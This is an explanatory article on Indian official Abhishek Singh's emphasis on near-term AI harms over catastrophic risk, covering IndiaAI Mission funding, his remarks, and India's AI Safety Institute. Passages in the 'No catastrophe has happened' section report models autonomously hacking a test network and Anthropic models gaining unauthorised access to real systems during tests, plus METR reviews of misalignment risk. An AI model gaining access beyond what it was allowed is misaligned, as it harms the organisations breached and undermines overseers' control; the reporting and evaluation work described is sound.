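# Abhishek Singh on near-term AI harms and existential risk

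## Who Abhishek Singh is and the two kinds of AI risk

Abhishek Singh is an Indian civil servant who ran the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme, until the end of March 2026. In that post he argued that India should first deal with the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions, fraud and deepfakes (fabricated video or audio of real people), and with the people AI does not reach. He did not deny that AI could cause a catastrophe, but he gave that risk lower priority. Governments and researchers have long disagreed about which should come first. Singh's view carries some weight because India is the world's most populous country, funds its own AI models and hosted the fourth international AI summit in February 2026.

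### A career in digital administration

Singh joined the Indian Administrative Service, the permanent corps that fills most senior posts in Indian government, in 1995. The service assigns each recruit to a state or group of states, and it assigned Singh to Nagaland, in the far north-east. He has two engineering degrees from the Indian Institute of Technology in Kanpur and a master's in public administration from Harvard, according to Indian Television Dot Com's *Abhishek Singh appointed director general of National Testing Agency* (2026). In his field postings in Nagaland and Uttar Pradesh, he dealt with floods, elections and a polio eradication campaign. From 2014 to 2017 he was an executive director of the Food Corporation of India, the state grain agency, and for the next two years he was principal secretary to Nagaland's chief minister.

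On 2 October 2019 he began what he later called his second stint at the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), according to Tech Observer's *Abhishek Singh, IndiaAI chief, named NTA Director General in reshuffle*. Over the next five years he headed several national digital services, according to SEMICON India's conference biography, *Abhishek Singh*: MyGov, a website through which ministries consult the public; the National e-Governance Division, which helps departments put services online; Digital India Corporation, a government company that carries out MeitY's programmes; and Karmayogi Bharat, which trains civil servants. He then became an Additional Secretary at the ministry, responsible for AI, emerging technologies, cybersecurity and digital skills. He later also took over the National Informatics Centre, which runs much of the central government's computing.

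Elets eGov's *Abhishek Singh* calls his post as chief executive of the Mission an "additional charge", the Indian term for an office held on top of a main one. His tenure fell between the Mission's approval in March 2024 and his transfer on 31 March 2026.

By September 2025, *Time* magazine had put Singh on its list of the hundred most influential people in AI. Deccan Herald's *Who are persons of Indian origin in Time's 2025 list* (2025) summarised the entry, in which Singh emphasised using voice technology to reach the 500 million Indians who have less access to the internet. His example was a farmer who rings a free number and asks what to do about a crop. This concern fits his years as an administrator putting public services online, and it helps to explain why he counted exclusion among the problems of AI.

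### What the IndiaAI Mission pays for

The Cabinet approved the Mission on 7 March 2024 with a five-year budget of 10,371.92 crore rupees (about 104 billion rupees, or roughly 1.25 billion US dollars at the time). PMIndia's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem* explains the purpose of each of the Mission's seven components. *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), a written answer to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, lists the funding for each.

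| Component | Purpose | Crore rupees | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | Chips for start-ups and researchers | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation Centre | AI models built in India | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Startup Financing | Capital for AI companies | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| FutureSkills | University places, fellowships, teaching labs | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Application Development | AI for farming, health, government and similar uses | 689.05 | 6.6% |
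| Datasets Platform | Shared non-personal data | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Safe & Trusted AI | Tools and guidelines for responsible AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |
| Overheads and contingency | Administration | 102.69 | 1.0% |

The Mission moved fastest on computing power, its largest item. The original target was 10,000 graphics processing units, the chips that train and run AI models. By the end of 2025 there were 38,000, which users could rent at a subsidised 65 rupees an hour, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Transforming India with AI* (2025). By then the Mission had also chosen twelve teams, from more than 500 proposals, to build models on Indian data and in Indian languages. Its data platform held over 5,500 datasets, and fellowships were to support 13,500 students.

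Spending from the five-year budget started slowly. *Announcements on AI in the 2025-26 Union Budget*, from CeRAI, a research centre for responsible AI, puts the 2025–26 allocation at 2,000 crore, up 1,056 per cent from the previous year's revised figure. That implies only about 173 crore in 2024–25, less than two per cent of the five-year total.

Safety received 20.46 crore, a fifth of what the Mission set aside for overheads. The amount is an imperfect measure of how seriously the Mission took risk, because university research costs far less than chips, and work on fraud or cybercrime also draws on other budgets, such as those of the police. The safety budget also funds work on near-term harms. Its first eight projects dealt with matters such as bias, privacy, the auditing of algorithms and ways to explain an AI system's decisions. The budget therefore does not show the Mission funding work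 on near-term harms at the expense of work on catastrophic risk, since both received far less than capacity building. But if exclusion counts as a harm, as it did for Singh, much of the spending on Indian-language models and on applications for farming and health can count as work on near-term harms, and the Mission looks much closer to his stated priorities.

### What its chief executive could decide

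Singh ran the programme but did not set the government's AI policy. The Cabinet, chaired by the prime minister, had approved the Mission's total budget and its components. A division of Digital India Corporation, also called IndiaAI, carried out the programme by inviting bids from suppliers of computing power, running competitions and selecting projects. This gave the division's head real influence over who received chips and grants, but a large shift of money, say from computing to safety, would presumably have needed approval from above.

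Singh ranked below the ministry's Secretary, S. Krishnan, its most senior civil servant; a junior minister, Jitin Prasada, who answered for the Mission in the Rajya Sabha; and the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw. The government's chief scientific adviser unveiled MeitY's national guidelines on AI governance, and Digital India's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* listed Singh after Krishnan among the officials present.

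In April 2026, just after Singh left, the government created an AI Governance and Economic Group to coordinate policy across ministries and regulators, with Vaishnaw as chairman, according to Rediff's *India Forms AI Governance Body Led by Ashwini Vaishnaw*. This made the minister's authority more formal. A committee of experts advises the group, but the group and the ministries concerned make the final decisions, according to Tech Observer. Singh's remarks are thus good evidence of how the official in charge of the programme thought about risk, but where they go further than the minister's own statements, they do not by themselves establish what India's policy was.

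### The transfer of March 2026

On 31 March 2026 the Cabinet's appointments committee moved Singh to the National Testing Agency, which runs the national entrance examinations for medicine, engineering and the universities. Business Today (2026) noted that the order came a month after the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, which had drawn criticism for logistical and security lapses. The agency had also faced problems, most notably the alleged leak of the 2024 medical entrance paper.

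There is little evidence that the transfer was a punishment. Tech Observer knew of no official document linking the move to the summit, and the order was part of a wider reshuffle. The government raised the new post to the rank and pay of Secretary, one step above Singh's old rank. It had already cleared him for that level in February, according to *Abhishek Singh of IndiaAI Mission named director general of National Testing Agency* (2026). His term at MeitY was already due to end by 20 June 2026, under an extension described in Indian Masterminds' *Central Deputation Tenure of IAS Officer Abhishek Singh Extended*. Neither Business Today nor Tech Observer connects the transfer with his views on AI risk.

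The Mission then had no chief executive for about two months, until Saurabh Vijay took charge on 5 June 2026, as Webindia123's *UIDAI CEO Saurabh Vijay takes charge as CEO of IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reported. Vijay already headed the Unique Identification Authority of India, which runs the Aadhaar biometric identity system. He kept that job, so the Mission was again an additional charge, as Tripathi explains in *IAS Officers Saurabh Vijay and Priyank Bharti Get Key Digital Governance Roles*.

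Singh still headed the testing agency in mid-September 2026, when The Sentinel published an interview with him in *NTA aims to export Indian exam system as global 'digital public good'* (2026). He discussed using AI against cheating in exams. His views on AI risk date from his years at MeitY and cannot be taken as the Mission's position under Vijay.

### Near-term harms and catastrophic risk

Near-term harms are the damage that AI systems in use today already do. In India, for example, a diagnostic tool trained mostly on data from patients at a few big-city hospitals may miss disease in people who hardly appear in that data, such as villagers who seldom see a specialist. Its average accuracy can still look excellent, because those people are also scarce in the developer's test data. One of the Mission's first safety projects, at the National Institute of Technology in Raipur, was to reduce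 bias in health-care systems, according to the Rajya Sabha answer.

The term also covers the exclusion of people whom AI does not serve, although this is a slightly odd fit. A biased diagnosis injures a patient, whereas a farmer whose language a chatbot does not support misses a benefit that others enjoy. Exclusion therefore mostly requires more AI, rather than the checks on AI systems that bias requires.

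Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A frontier model is usually ordinary a year or two later. Companies in the United States and China build most of these models, so India's government can examine most of them before release only if the company or its home government allows it.

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes harm on a very large scale, through misuse, accident or loss of human control. One example is a small group using a frontier model to design and make a virus deadlier than any in circulation, and then releasing it. Nobody has done this, so the case for taking the risk seriously rests on tests of what models can do and on reasoning about what comes next, whereas the case for acting on fraud can rest on police files. Existential risk is the most extreme form of catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes human extinction or permanently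 ruins humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed fifty million people would be catastrophic but not existential, so someone who thinks extinction is far-fetched may still have good reason to worry about such a pandemic.

Governments discussed these larger risks at the AI Safety Summit, which Britain held at Bletchley in November 2023. It was the first in the series of summits that later came to New Delhi. Around the same time, Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test AI models for risk and develop ways to measure it. India announced its own in January 2025.

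### A hard case: the hacking of banks

A biased diagnosis and an engineered virus seem to fall clearly into different categories, but AI-assisted hacking of banks is harder to place.

A criminal might ask a chatbot to write a message in fluent Marathi that appears to come from a bank. If a customer believes it and types in a password, the criminal can empty that customer's account. This is a near-term harm and a familiar kind of crime. In October 2024 the Mission and the Indian Cybercrime Coordination Centre launched a competition for AI tools to prevent cybercrime, which received 263 responses.

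With a stronger model, the criminal could find an unknown flaw in the bank's software and write the code to exploit it, and would no longer have to deceive a customer. If several banks use the same software, the same flaw would expose all of them, and many copies of the model could attack at once. The theft might come to hundreds of crores, a serious loss but one that banks and insurers could probably absorb. A larger attack, which most people would call a catastrophe, could corrupt account records and stop electronic payments across the country for weeks. Employers could not pay wages, shops could not restock, and people who have never used AI would run short of food and medicine.

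Throughout this series, the crime stays the same in kind while the model gradually becomes more capable, the targets multiply and recovery takes longer. The difficulty comes from the terms themselves. "Near-term" refers to when a harm happens and "catastrophic" to its size, so one event, such as a national payments failure next month, could be both.

Some precautions, such as repairing security flaws quickly and keeping backups out of an intruder's reach, protect a bank against attacks of every size, from petty theft up. Others, such as testing a frontier model's hacking ability before release, make sense mainly for large attacks. Complaints to the police would not reveal the need for such a test, because people complain only after the harm is done.

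An official who puts near-term harms first may therefore mean that the state should act on harms that have already happened, or that it should act on any harm that could happen soon, however large. The two readings lead to the same policy on biased diagnosis but to different policies on the banks. The difference matters in Singh's case because his portfolio at MeitY included cybersecurity.

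## What Singh said, and whether the argument holds

The evidence for Singh's views comes from about a year of conference remarks and press interviews, mostly about chips, start-ups, Indian languages or the Delhi summit. He seldom spoke about catastrophic risk, and never for more than a sentence or two.

### The record from March 2025 to March 2026

On 19 March 2025 Singh appeared by video at a Mumbai conference of the Advertising Standards Council of India, the advertising industry's self-regulator. According to Manifest Media's *For AI in India, we don't feel the need for stringent regulations* (2025), he called bias "an inherent challenge" and mentioned image generators that draw a doctor as a man and a nurse as a woman. He also warned about deepfakes and fraudsters who use deceptive advertisements to obtain people's money or confidential data. He did not want India "at this stage" to copy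 the European Union's AI Act, which sets duties according to how risky a use of AI is. He said India would regulate what people do with AI rather than the technology itself, and compared this to road traffic, where vehicles need certificates and drivers need licences. Regulators would evaluate AI tools in high-risk fields such as health care before deployment, he said.

By October he was describing a narrower role for regulators. On the 7th he told a conference on AI governance that India had chosen to regulate only the harm that AI can cause, as The Week's *To encourage innovation we chose to regulate only harm caused by AI* reported. If an application hurt people, the regulator for that sector would deal with it: the Indian Council of Medical Research in health care, or the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, in finance. A regulator that waits for harm loses the chance to prevent the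 first injury by evaluating a tool before release. Singh left the earlier promise out of the October version, though he may not have meant to drop it.

He also sat on the committee that drafted the national guidelines on AI governance. In a statement that Digital India published for their launch in November, he promised a "safe, trustworthy, and responsible ecosystem" that would also strengthen the AI economy.

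Singh's most direct remarks on catastrophic risk date from February 2026, shortly before the Delhi summit. Sejal Sharma (2026), in *Not in AGI race, sovereignty is our aim*, quoted him as saying that India was not in "the race for artificial general intelligence" (AGI), an AI able to do any intellectual task a human can. He said India's priority was systems that work for its whole population. He then told Transformer, an AI policy publication, that "the conversations have moved on from Bletchley Park" (*India's AI summit is trying to do too much*). He granted that "the risks are there", giving Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as an example, but said that in the previous two years "the worst has not come true". He said the safety and security of frontier models "remain on the table".

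After the summit, Singh told the Swiss science network Swissnex that he did not see AI as a race. He said the idea was for AI to benefit everyone "while reducing potential harm" (*Looking Forward to Advancing New Delhi Summit Commitments with Switzerland*).

### Did he call the larger risk speculative?

Singh's remarks support the common summary that he puts practical harms ahead of existential risk, but not its description of that risk as "speculative". He said the risks "are there", which suggests he does not think them imaginary. The word "speculative" comes from commentators such as the Center for the Study of Organized Hate (2026), a research group that criticised "the speculative existential risk narrative". The phrase "hypothetical scenarios" comes from Singh's colleague Shikha Dahiya, not from Singh.

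His remark about Bletchley is harder to interpret. It accurately described what governments were discussing, and Transformer agreed with it while regretting the change. Singh may have been reporting the change without endorsing it, but as one of the summit's lead organisers, he had also helped to bring it about.

The notes to two podcasts do not have Singh comparing catastrophic risk with present harm. Those to Centre for Communication Governance's *Exploring India's AI Ambitions and the 2026 AI Impact Summit* (2025), from May, mention balancing innovation with safety and using existing regulation against "user and data harms". Those to Oxford Policy Pod's *From Safety to Impact* (2025), from December, describe India as moving the debate beyond the "Safety" focus of the early summits, and Singh as arguing for global rules that put responsible use ahead of "restrictive development". That wording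 is the student producers', however. The common summary is therefore an inference. It fairly describes what he wanted India to work on, but does not reliably show how likely he thought a catastrophe was.

He had met people who take the risk seriously. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative Hosts Pre-Summit Dialogue in New Delhi* lists him at a closed-door meeting on AI safety with staff of Britain's safety institute and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for warning that people could lose control of AI.

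### The argument in five premises

Singh's scattered remarks fit together into an argument with five premises:

1. AI is already doing harm, and the exclusion of people it does not serve is part of that harm.
2. Existing law and sector regulators can deal with it.
3. Early rules would favour big foreign companies over Indian ones.
4. More than two years after Bletchley, no catastrophe has happened.
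5. India does not build frontier AI.

Singh concludes that India should work on present harms first and not pass a general AI law yet. The claims about existing law and early rules mainly support delaying legislation. The case for giving catastrophic risk lower priority depends much more on the absence of a catastrophe in the years since the Bletchley summit and on India's position as a user of other countries' models.

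### AI is already doing harm

Fraud was Singh's most concrete example. Indians made about 2.8 million cybercrime complaints in 2025 and lost an estimated 22,495 crore rupees (about 225 billion), according to Pramod Kumar Singh (2026), in *Panel turns heat on big tech*. Investment fraud accounted for about three-quarters of the losses. The New Indian Express' *Over 80 per cent of India's cyber fraud losses since 2020 reported* (2026) gives a government total of 45,344 crore rupees in losses for 2024 and 2025 combined.

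None of these figures separates out AI. The National Crime Records Bureau, which compiles police statistics, sorts fraud into categories such as online banking, payment cards, investment schemes and phone calls. The government gave Parliament a list of these categories, reported in The Pioneer's *Telangana ranked first in cyber fraud* (2026), and none of them is for AI. The home ministry does track "digital arrest" scams, in which a caller poses as a police officer and demands money. They made up nearly 8 per cent of losses over six years, according to Somendra Sharma in *Citizens Lost Over ₹52,976 Crore To Cyber Frauds In 6 Years*. The caller might use a cloned voice or a fake video background, but the scam also works without either.

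The totals show little sign of an AI effect. Subtracting the 2025 figure from the two-year total leaves about 22,850 crore for 2024, so reported losses were flat over a year in which tools for faking voices and faces kept improving. AI could still have had an effect, because losses might have fallen without it, and victims often cannot tell whether a machine wrote the message that fooled them. The figures show that fraud is a huge problem in India, but not how much of it involves AI. Singh could reply that the state should fight fraud either way. That is a good reason for better policing and safer payments, but it gives little help in deciding which AI risks should come first.

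Singh told Voice&Data that around 500 million Indians are excluded from any meaningful use of online services because web addresses are in English, many people are uncomfortable typing, and even a captcha can stop them. He again proposed voice technology as the remedy. This would do less for people without a phone or a signal, and The American Bazaar's summary of a podcast he recorded at Davos lists access to smartphones and connectivity among the barriers, along with literacy.

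Bringing these people online could worsen the fraud problem, since they have had little practice spotting scams. Addressing one of Singh's two main examples of present harm could therefore worsen the other.

Even if every example holds, present harms do not make future harms smaller. A health ministry that treats dengue every monsoon also has to prepare for a pandemic. The best defence of Singh's argument is that trained staff are scarce, so an official who spends the year on frontier models cannot spend it on biased diagnosis. This is somewhat persuasive for research and testing, but much less so for a precaution such as repairing the banks' software, which protects against both kinds of harm.

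### Existing law can deal with it

In Mumbai, Singh said the Information Technology Act and the penal code were enough to deal with deepfakes and misinformation. Others in the government agreed. Krishnan, the ministry's Secretary, said in Digital India's account of the November launch that the focus remained on "using existing legislation wherever possible". A colleague, Safirulla, told ETV Bharat the authorities could already prosecute people who make deepfakes. The ministry had tried a stricter approach in March 2024, when it told companies to get permission before deploying certain AI models in India. It withdrew the order after sharp criticism, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024).

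Yet the government was adding rules while its officials called the law sufficient. In October 2025 it published draft rules on synthetic content, meaning text, images, sound or video generated or altered by AI. Large platforms and AI tools would have to label this content and embed a permanent identifier in the file. Platforms would also have to ask users whether their uploads were AI-generated. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IT Minister Vaishnaw Warns Deepfakes Threaten Democracy* describes the draft, on which the ministry was still consulting that December. A separate change already gave platforms 36 hours to remove unlawful content after a court order or an official notice. IT Minister Vaishnaw said the aim was to give the law "more teeth".

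Raj (2025) reported in *New AI law to be modelled on IT Act* on 3 November that the ministry would soon bring out a comprehensive AI law. Krishnan made his remark about existing legislation two days later.

Singh's premise still holds if "existing law" includes new rules made under an old statute. The draft amended the Information Technology Rules of 2021, which were issued under an Act that Parliament passed in 2000, so the ministry needed no new Act. But this reading makes the premise much weaker, because it means the old law is enough as long as the ministry keeps adding to it.

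Sector regulators have a different problem, because a single fraud can cross several sectors within hours. A victim sees an advertisement on a social network, joins a WhatsApp group, installs a fake trading app and sends money from a bank. The Reserve Bank supervises only the bank. Police in Hyderabad counted 2,367 cybercrime cases linked to Meta's platforms from 2024 to mid-2026. Pramod Kumar Singh reported that almost 90 per cent involved WhatsApp and nearly two-thirds were fake investment schemes. In August 2026 Nishikant Dubey, the chairman of a parliamentary committee, asked why the platforms' monthly compliance reports had no separate category for fraud. One platform had put 92 per cent of its complaints under "Other".

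The police have a national reporting system that helps banks stop a transfer before the money disappears. By June 2026 it had saved more than 11,158 crore rupees, according to The Pioneer. *Cyber fraud reporting system helped save Rs 11K crore since 2021* (Ranjan, 2026) puts the losses above 55,000 crore. Existing institutions can prevent some of the losses from fraud, but they still fail to stop most of the stolen money.

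A frontier model that can break into networks fits this arrangement even less well, because it belongs to no sector before an attack. The Reserve Bank can make banks strengthen their defences, but it has no obvious power to examine a foreign company's model before its release.

### Early rules would favour big companies

Singh put this argument most clearly in October 2025. In remarks carried by The Week, he said that if regulation came in now, "we might be giving some advantage to the big tech" and holding back India's own industry and researchers. In March he had said that strict rules raise compliance costs for start-ups.

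The mechanism is plausible. Suppose a law requires every developer to commission an audit that costs two crore rupees. A large company would barely notice, while a start-up with ten crore in the bank would lose a fifth of its money before it had any customers. The premise is still a reasonable guess, because Singh offered no figures and the permission order of 2024 did not last long enough to show how such a rule affects Indian companies.

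Singh's argument also applies mainly to rules that treat every developer alike. A legislature can limit a safety law to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, or to companies above a certain revenue. Such a law would bind the largest American and Chinese developers and exempt almost every Indian start-up, so the argument gives little reason to oppose it.

He could answer that thresholds usually change after legislators set them, and that Indian companies building on a foreign model would suffer if its owner withdrew it from India to avoid the rules. He also hoped that Indian developers would outgrow any exemption. He told Swissnex that India was "a bit behind the US and China" and could catch up with the best in the world. These are good reasons to draft a frontier law carefully and to revise it as the industry grows.

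### No catastrophe has happened

Singh was right that the worst had not come true, and it still hasn't. How much this shows about the risk depends on how likely a catastrophe was over that period. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 10 per cent a year, two years would still pass without one 81 per cent of the time. If it were 1 per cent a year, the figure would be 98 per cent. Someone who initially thought these two estimates equally likely should, after two years without a catastrophe, favour the lower one by only about 55 to 45. The calculation also assumes a constant yearly risk, but the models of 2026 can do far more than those of 2023.

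The strongest new evidence on the other side comes from Britain's safety institute, now called the AI Security Institute. It built a simulated company network named Zero Energy with no deliberate way in, and had the security design reviewed. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the institute's tests of whether OpenAI's models could break in anyway. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on all twelve attempts without human help, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. The testers had switched off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start, so the result does not mean that a customer could use the public version to break into a bank's network. Britain's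 cybersecurity agency nevertheless told organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reached a calmer conclusion in October 2026 when it reviewed the AI company Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was little risk of the company's models causing a catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on safeguards or training, and judged Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". In November, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section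 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again found the catastrophic risk from the July models low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The British test and the METR reviews do not contradict each other. They concern different companies' models, and a model can be very good at hacking on request without having dangerous aims of its own. But METR's reason for calm weakens as models improve, and the British test shows how quickly one important capability has improved. Singh's premise has the same weakness, because it describes the models of the past two years and a policy has to work for those of the next two.

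Some warning signs also stay hidden for months, so a government that judges risk by what has visibly gone wrong will often be working from an incomplete record. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. One case dated from January 2026, the month before Singh spoke to Transformer, but Anthropic did not discover it until August, so Singh could not have known about it. It was not a catastrophe, and a search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

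In Singh's defence, he acknowledged the risks in the same interview, and a government cannot prepare equally for everything that has not happened. His remark gives India a reason not to panic, but it does little to justify leaving frontier models unexamined.

### India does not build frontier AI

India has far less to spend on AI than the companies racing to build AGI. Takshashila Institution's *Not The AI Sovereignty We Want, But The One We Can Get* (2026) compares the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget with the 91 billion dollars that Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent on capital projects in 2025. On those figures, Alphabet spends about as much in a day as the Mission does in an average year. By staying out of the AGI race, as Singh said it had, India gives up nothing it could easily have won.

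Staying out does spare India some dangers. An Indian laboratory is unlikely to lose control of a frontier model if it has not trained one, and foreign spies will not come to India to steal one. But most of the harm such a model could do would cross borders. If a criminal group used one to attack payment systems, it could reach Indian banks as easily as American ones, and perhaps more easily where their software is older. An engineered virus would spread to India no matter who designed it.

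In some ways a country that only uses frontier AI is more exposed than one that builds it. Its officials may learn of a model's dangerous abilities only when the developer publishes them, and they have no say over when the model goes on sale. *India's AI Gambit*, a report from the Indian think tank NatStrat, warns that weak global control of advanced AI would have "major consequences for India", and suggests national security reports on advanced AI, including foreign systems. In the Davos podcast, as The American Bazaar summarised it, Singh also argued that countries cannot rely completely on foreign systems, especially for strategic and sensitive uses. If dependence on foreign models is dangerous enough to justify building Indian ones, it is hard to see why it should make the dangers of those foreign models a lower priority.

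The strongest form of Singh's case is probably that Indian officials may achieve more by working on things India can decide, such as whether a villager gets a sound diagnosis, than by trying to influence how OpenAI or a Chinese laboratory trains its next model. This argument does not require catastrophe to be unlikely. But India can also strengthen its own banks and hospitals, and it has a very large market to bargain with. Singh was already bargaining in February 2026, when he told Transformer that he hoped frontier companies would share data with governments on how people use their models, so that governments could plan training for workers. India could ask the same companies for the results of their hacking tests.

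## India's AI Safety Institute and the harms it works on

India's AI Safety Institute, which Singh's Mission was to host, is a natural body to obtain and interpret such test results. Its design and the research the Mission has funded show how far the government shared his priorities.

### From debate to announcement

In August 2024 the Carnegie Endowment's Indian centre argued for a national institute. It said the institute would give expert support to the safety tools the Mission was already developing, and that domestic testing could "help counteract burdensome regulation". India had also signed the Bletchley declaration and a ministerial statement at the second AI summit, in Seoul, and both endorsed the idea of such institutes.

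In *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes*, Chaudhuri (2024), the centre's director, reported that the people he asked in government and industry were divided over whether India should have an institute. Supporters wanted India to help set global standards rather than leave them to richer countries, and thought an institute could supply testing skills that the government lacked. Sceptics feared another layer of bureaucracy and wondered whether India was considering the idea only because the West wanted it to. Chaudhuri suggested a body well away from regulation, perhaps at a leading technology university, with laboratories for people working on farming, water or health. He added that it did not need to be called an institute.

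The ministry then consulted companies, academics, civil society groups and international bodies. According to Mondaq's *India's AI Safety Institute*, participants agreed that the institute should have no regulatory powers, and several proposed a "hub-and-spoke" model, in which a small central office coordinates work done elsewhere. Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Safety Institute* recommended the same structure, with an advisory role and a focus on harms specific to India's society and languages.

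The government was slow to say which of these ideas it had accepted. In December 2024 Derek O'Brien, an opposition member of the Rajya Sabha, asked whether the institute would advise rather than regulate, and how the government would choose its members. MeitY's reply, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), described the consultation and discussed the Mission's other work at length, but answered neither question.

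Vaishnaw announced the institute on 30 January 2025, with Singh among the officials present. Under the plan in IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), the Mission would "incubate" the institute. Universities, research bodies and private companies would join by taking on projects, which would use Indian data and take account of the country's social and linguistic diversity. The money would come from the Mission's Safe & Trusted AI component.

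### What the institute lacks

The institute cannot make a company hand over a model, fix a fault or delay a release. Britain and the United States also set up their institutes without regulatory powers, and both relied on companies to cooperate.

More seriously, the government did not name a head for the institute or give its budget or staff numbers in the announcement, and it does not appear to have done so since. The closest budget figure is the 20.46 crore rupees for the whole Safe & Trusted AI component over five years.

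Official accounts disagree on whether the institute exists. In an interview published in March 2026, Shikha Dahiya, a director at the Mission, told Pant and Rudra of Elets Technomedia that India had established it to carry out risk assessments, safety tests and bias audits. A month earlier, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an official summary of the national guidelines, had listed the institute among new bodies that the guidelines recommended establishing. In October 2026 the Mission's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, was still looking ahead to the institute's "formal constitution", according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). The projects are probably under way, but the central office probably has not been set up, or at least not yet as a formal body.

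The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) give strategic oversight to a governance group and an expert committee, and assign "technical validation & safety research" to the AI Safety Institute. That description of the institute's role is broad enough to include testing frontier models.

### The thirteen projects

The Mission has chosen thirteen safety projects in two rounds. The table sorts them by main target. Its first-round projects are from the list in MeitY's parliamentary answer, and its second-round projects are from Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI scales up safe AI efforts with cutting-edge solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025).

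| Target | Project | Who runs it | Round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Synthetic data to correct biased datasets | IIT Roorkee | 1 |
| Bias | Reducing bias in health-care systems | NIT Raipur | 1 |
| Bias | Tools for assessing a model's fairness | IIIT Delhi, Telecommunication Engineering Centre | 1 |
| Bias | Gender bias in farming language models | Digital Futures Lab, Karya | 2 |
| Deepfakes | Saakshya, a detection and governance framework | IIT Jodhpur, IIT Madras | 2 |
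| Deepfakes | AI Vishleshak, for faked recordings and forged signatures | IIT Mandi, Himachal Pradesh forensic service | 2 |
| Deepfakes | Real-time detection of cloned voices | IIT Kharagpur | 2 |
| Privacy | Machine unlearning in generative models | IIT Jodhpur | 1 |
| Privacy | Explainable, privacy-preserving AI for security | DIAT Pune, Mindgraph | 1 |
| Privacy | Robust privacy-preserving machine learning | IIT Delhi, IIIT Delhi, IIT Dharwad, Telecommunication Engineering Centre | 1 |
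| Auditing | ParakhAI, an open-source toolkit for participatory audits | Civic Data Labs | 1 |
| Auditing | Track-LLM, for transparency and risk assessment | Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, Telecommunication Engineering Centre | 1 |
| Security testing | Anvil, for testing language models | Globals ITES, IIIT Dharwad | 2 |

Bias has four projects, deepfakes and privacy three each, auditing two and security testing one. No project is mainly about frontier risk.

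The sorting is approximate because some tools could serve more than one purpose. Machine unlearning makes a trained model forget particular data without retraining it from scratch. It can protect a patient whose records ended up in the training data, but a developer could also use it to remove instructions for making a toxin. Anvil is a penetration-testing tool, which people use to attack their own systems and find weaknesses before someone else does. If its builders added tests for hacking or weapons knowledge, it would come close to what the British institute does.

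Even so, the projects strongly support the view that India's safety research is about near-term harms. The institute inherited its research programme from the Mission, which had selected the first eight projects by December 2024 and invited proposals for the second round on 10 December, seven weeks before Vaishnaw announced the institute.

The second call was also open to other work. It covered watermarking and labelling, ethical frameworks, risk assessment, stress testing and deepfake detection, and drew more than 400 proposals. A committee that included technical experts picked five, three of them on deepfakes. The ministry's announcement does not describe the losing proposals, so it is unclear whether the committee rejected research on frontier risk or received none. None of the winning projects is mainly about watermarking, although the ministry published its draft labelling rules in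 the same month.

### How a detector and a bias study would work

The most ambitious of the deepfake projects is Saakshya, which Lokmat Times describes as a "multi-agent, RAG-enhanced framework". "Multi-agent" means that several AI programs divide up the work. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up relevant material in an outside collection before it answers. If a video showed a finance minister recommending a share scheme, one agent might check whether the lips match the sound, another might search for the original speech, and a third could weigh their findings and give a verdict. The lookup step lets engineers add examples of a new faking technique to the collection without retraining the whole detector.

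Police can make only limited use of a detector's results if nobody can explain them. IIT Mandi, which is building AI Vishleshak with a state forensic service, therefore aims to make the detector's results explainable, so that an examiner could point to the part of a recording that shows it is fake. IIT Kharagpur's detector has to be fast because a cloned voice on the telephone does harm during the call. All three detectors will need regular updates because people who make fakes can test them against the same detectors.

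In the bias study, Digital Futures Lab and Karya plan to measure gender bias in language models that advise farmers, and to publish the results as shared resources for testing other models. A simple method would be to ask a model the same question twice and change only the farmer's name. If Suresh asks how to raise his income from two acres and hears about tractor loans, while Sunita hears about kitchen gardens, the model has treated them differently for no good reason. Models vary their replies even to identical questions, so researchers would need many pairs of answers, in several languages. The study combines two of Singh's concerns, bias and exclusion. A woman who gets worse advice may lose income without learning that a man got better advice.

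### Real-world harms and hypothetical scenarios

Dahiya said in the March 2026 interview that the work focused on real-world harms "rather than hypothetical scenarios", and gave deepfakes, algorithmic bias, privacy violations and national security risks as examples. The first three closely match the projects. Her statement is more direct than anything on record from Singh, who had said a month earlier that the risks "are there".

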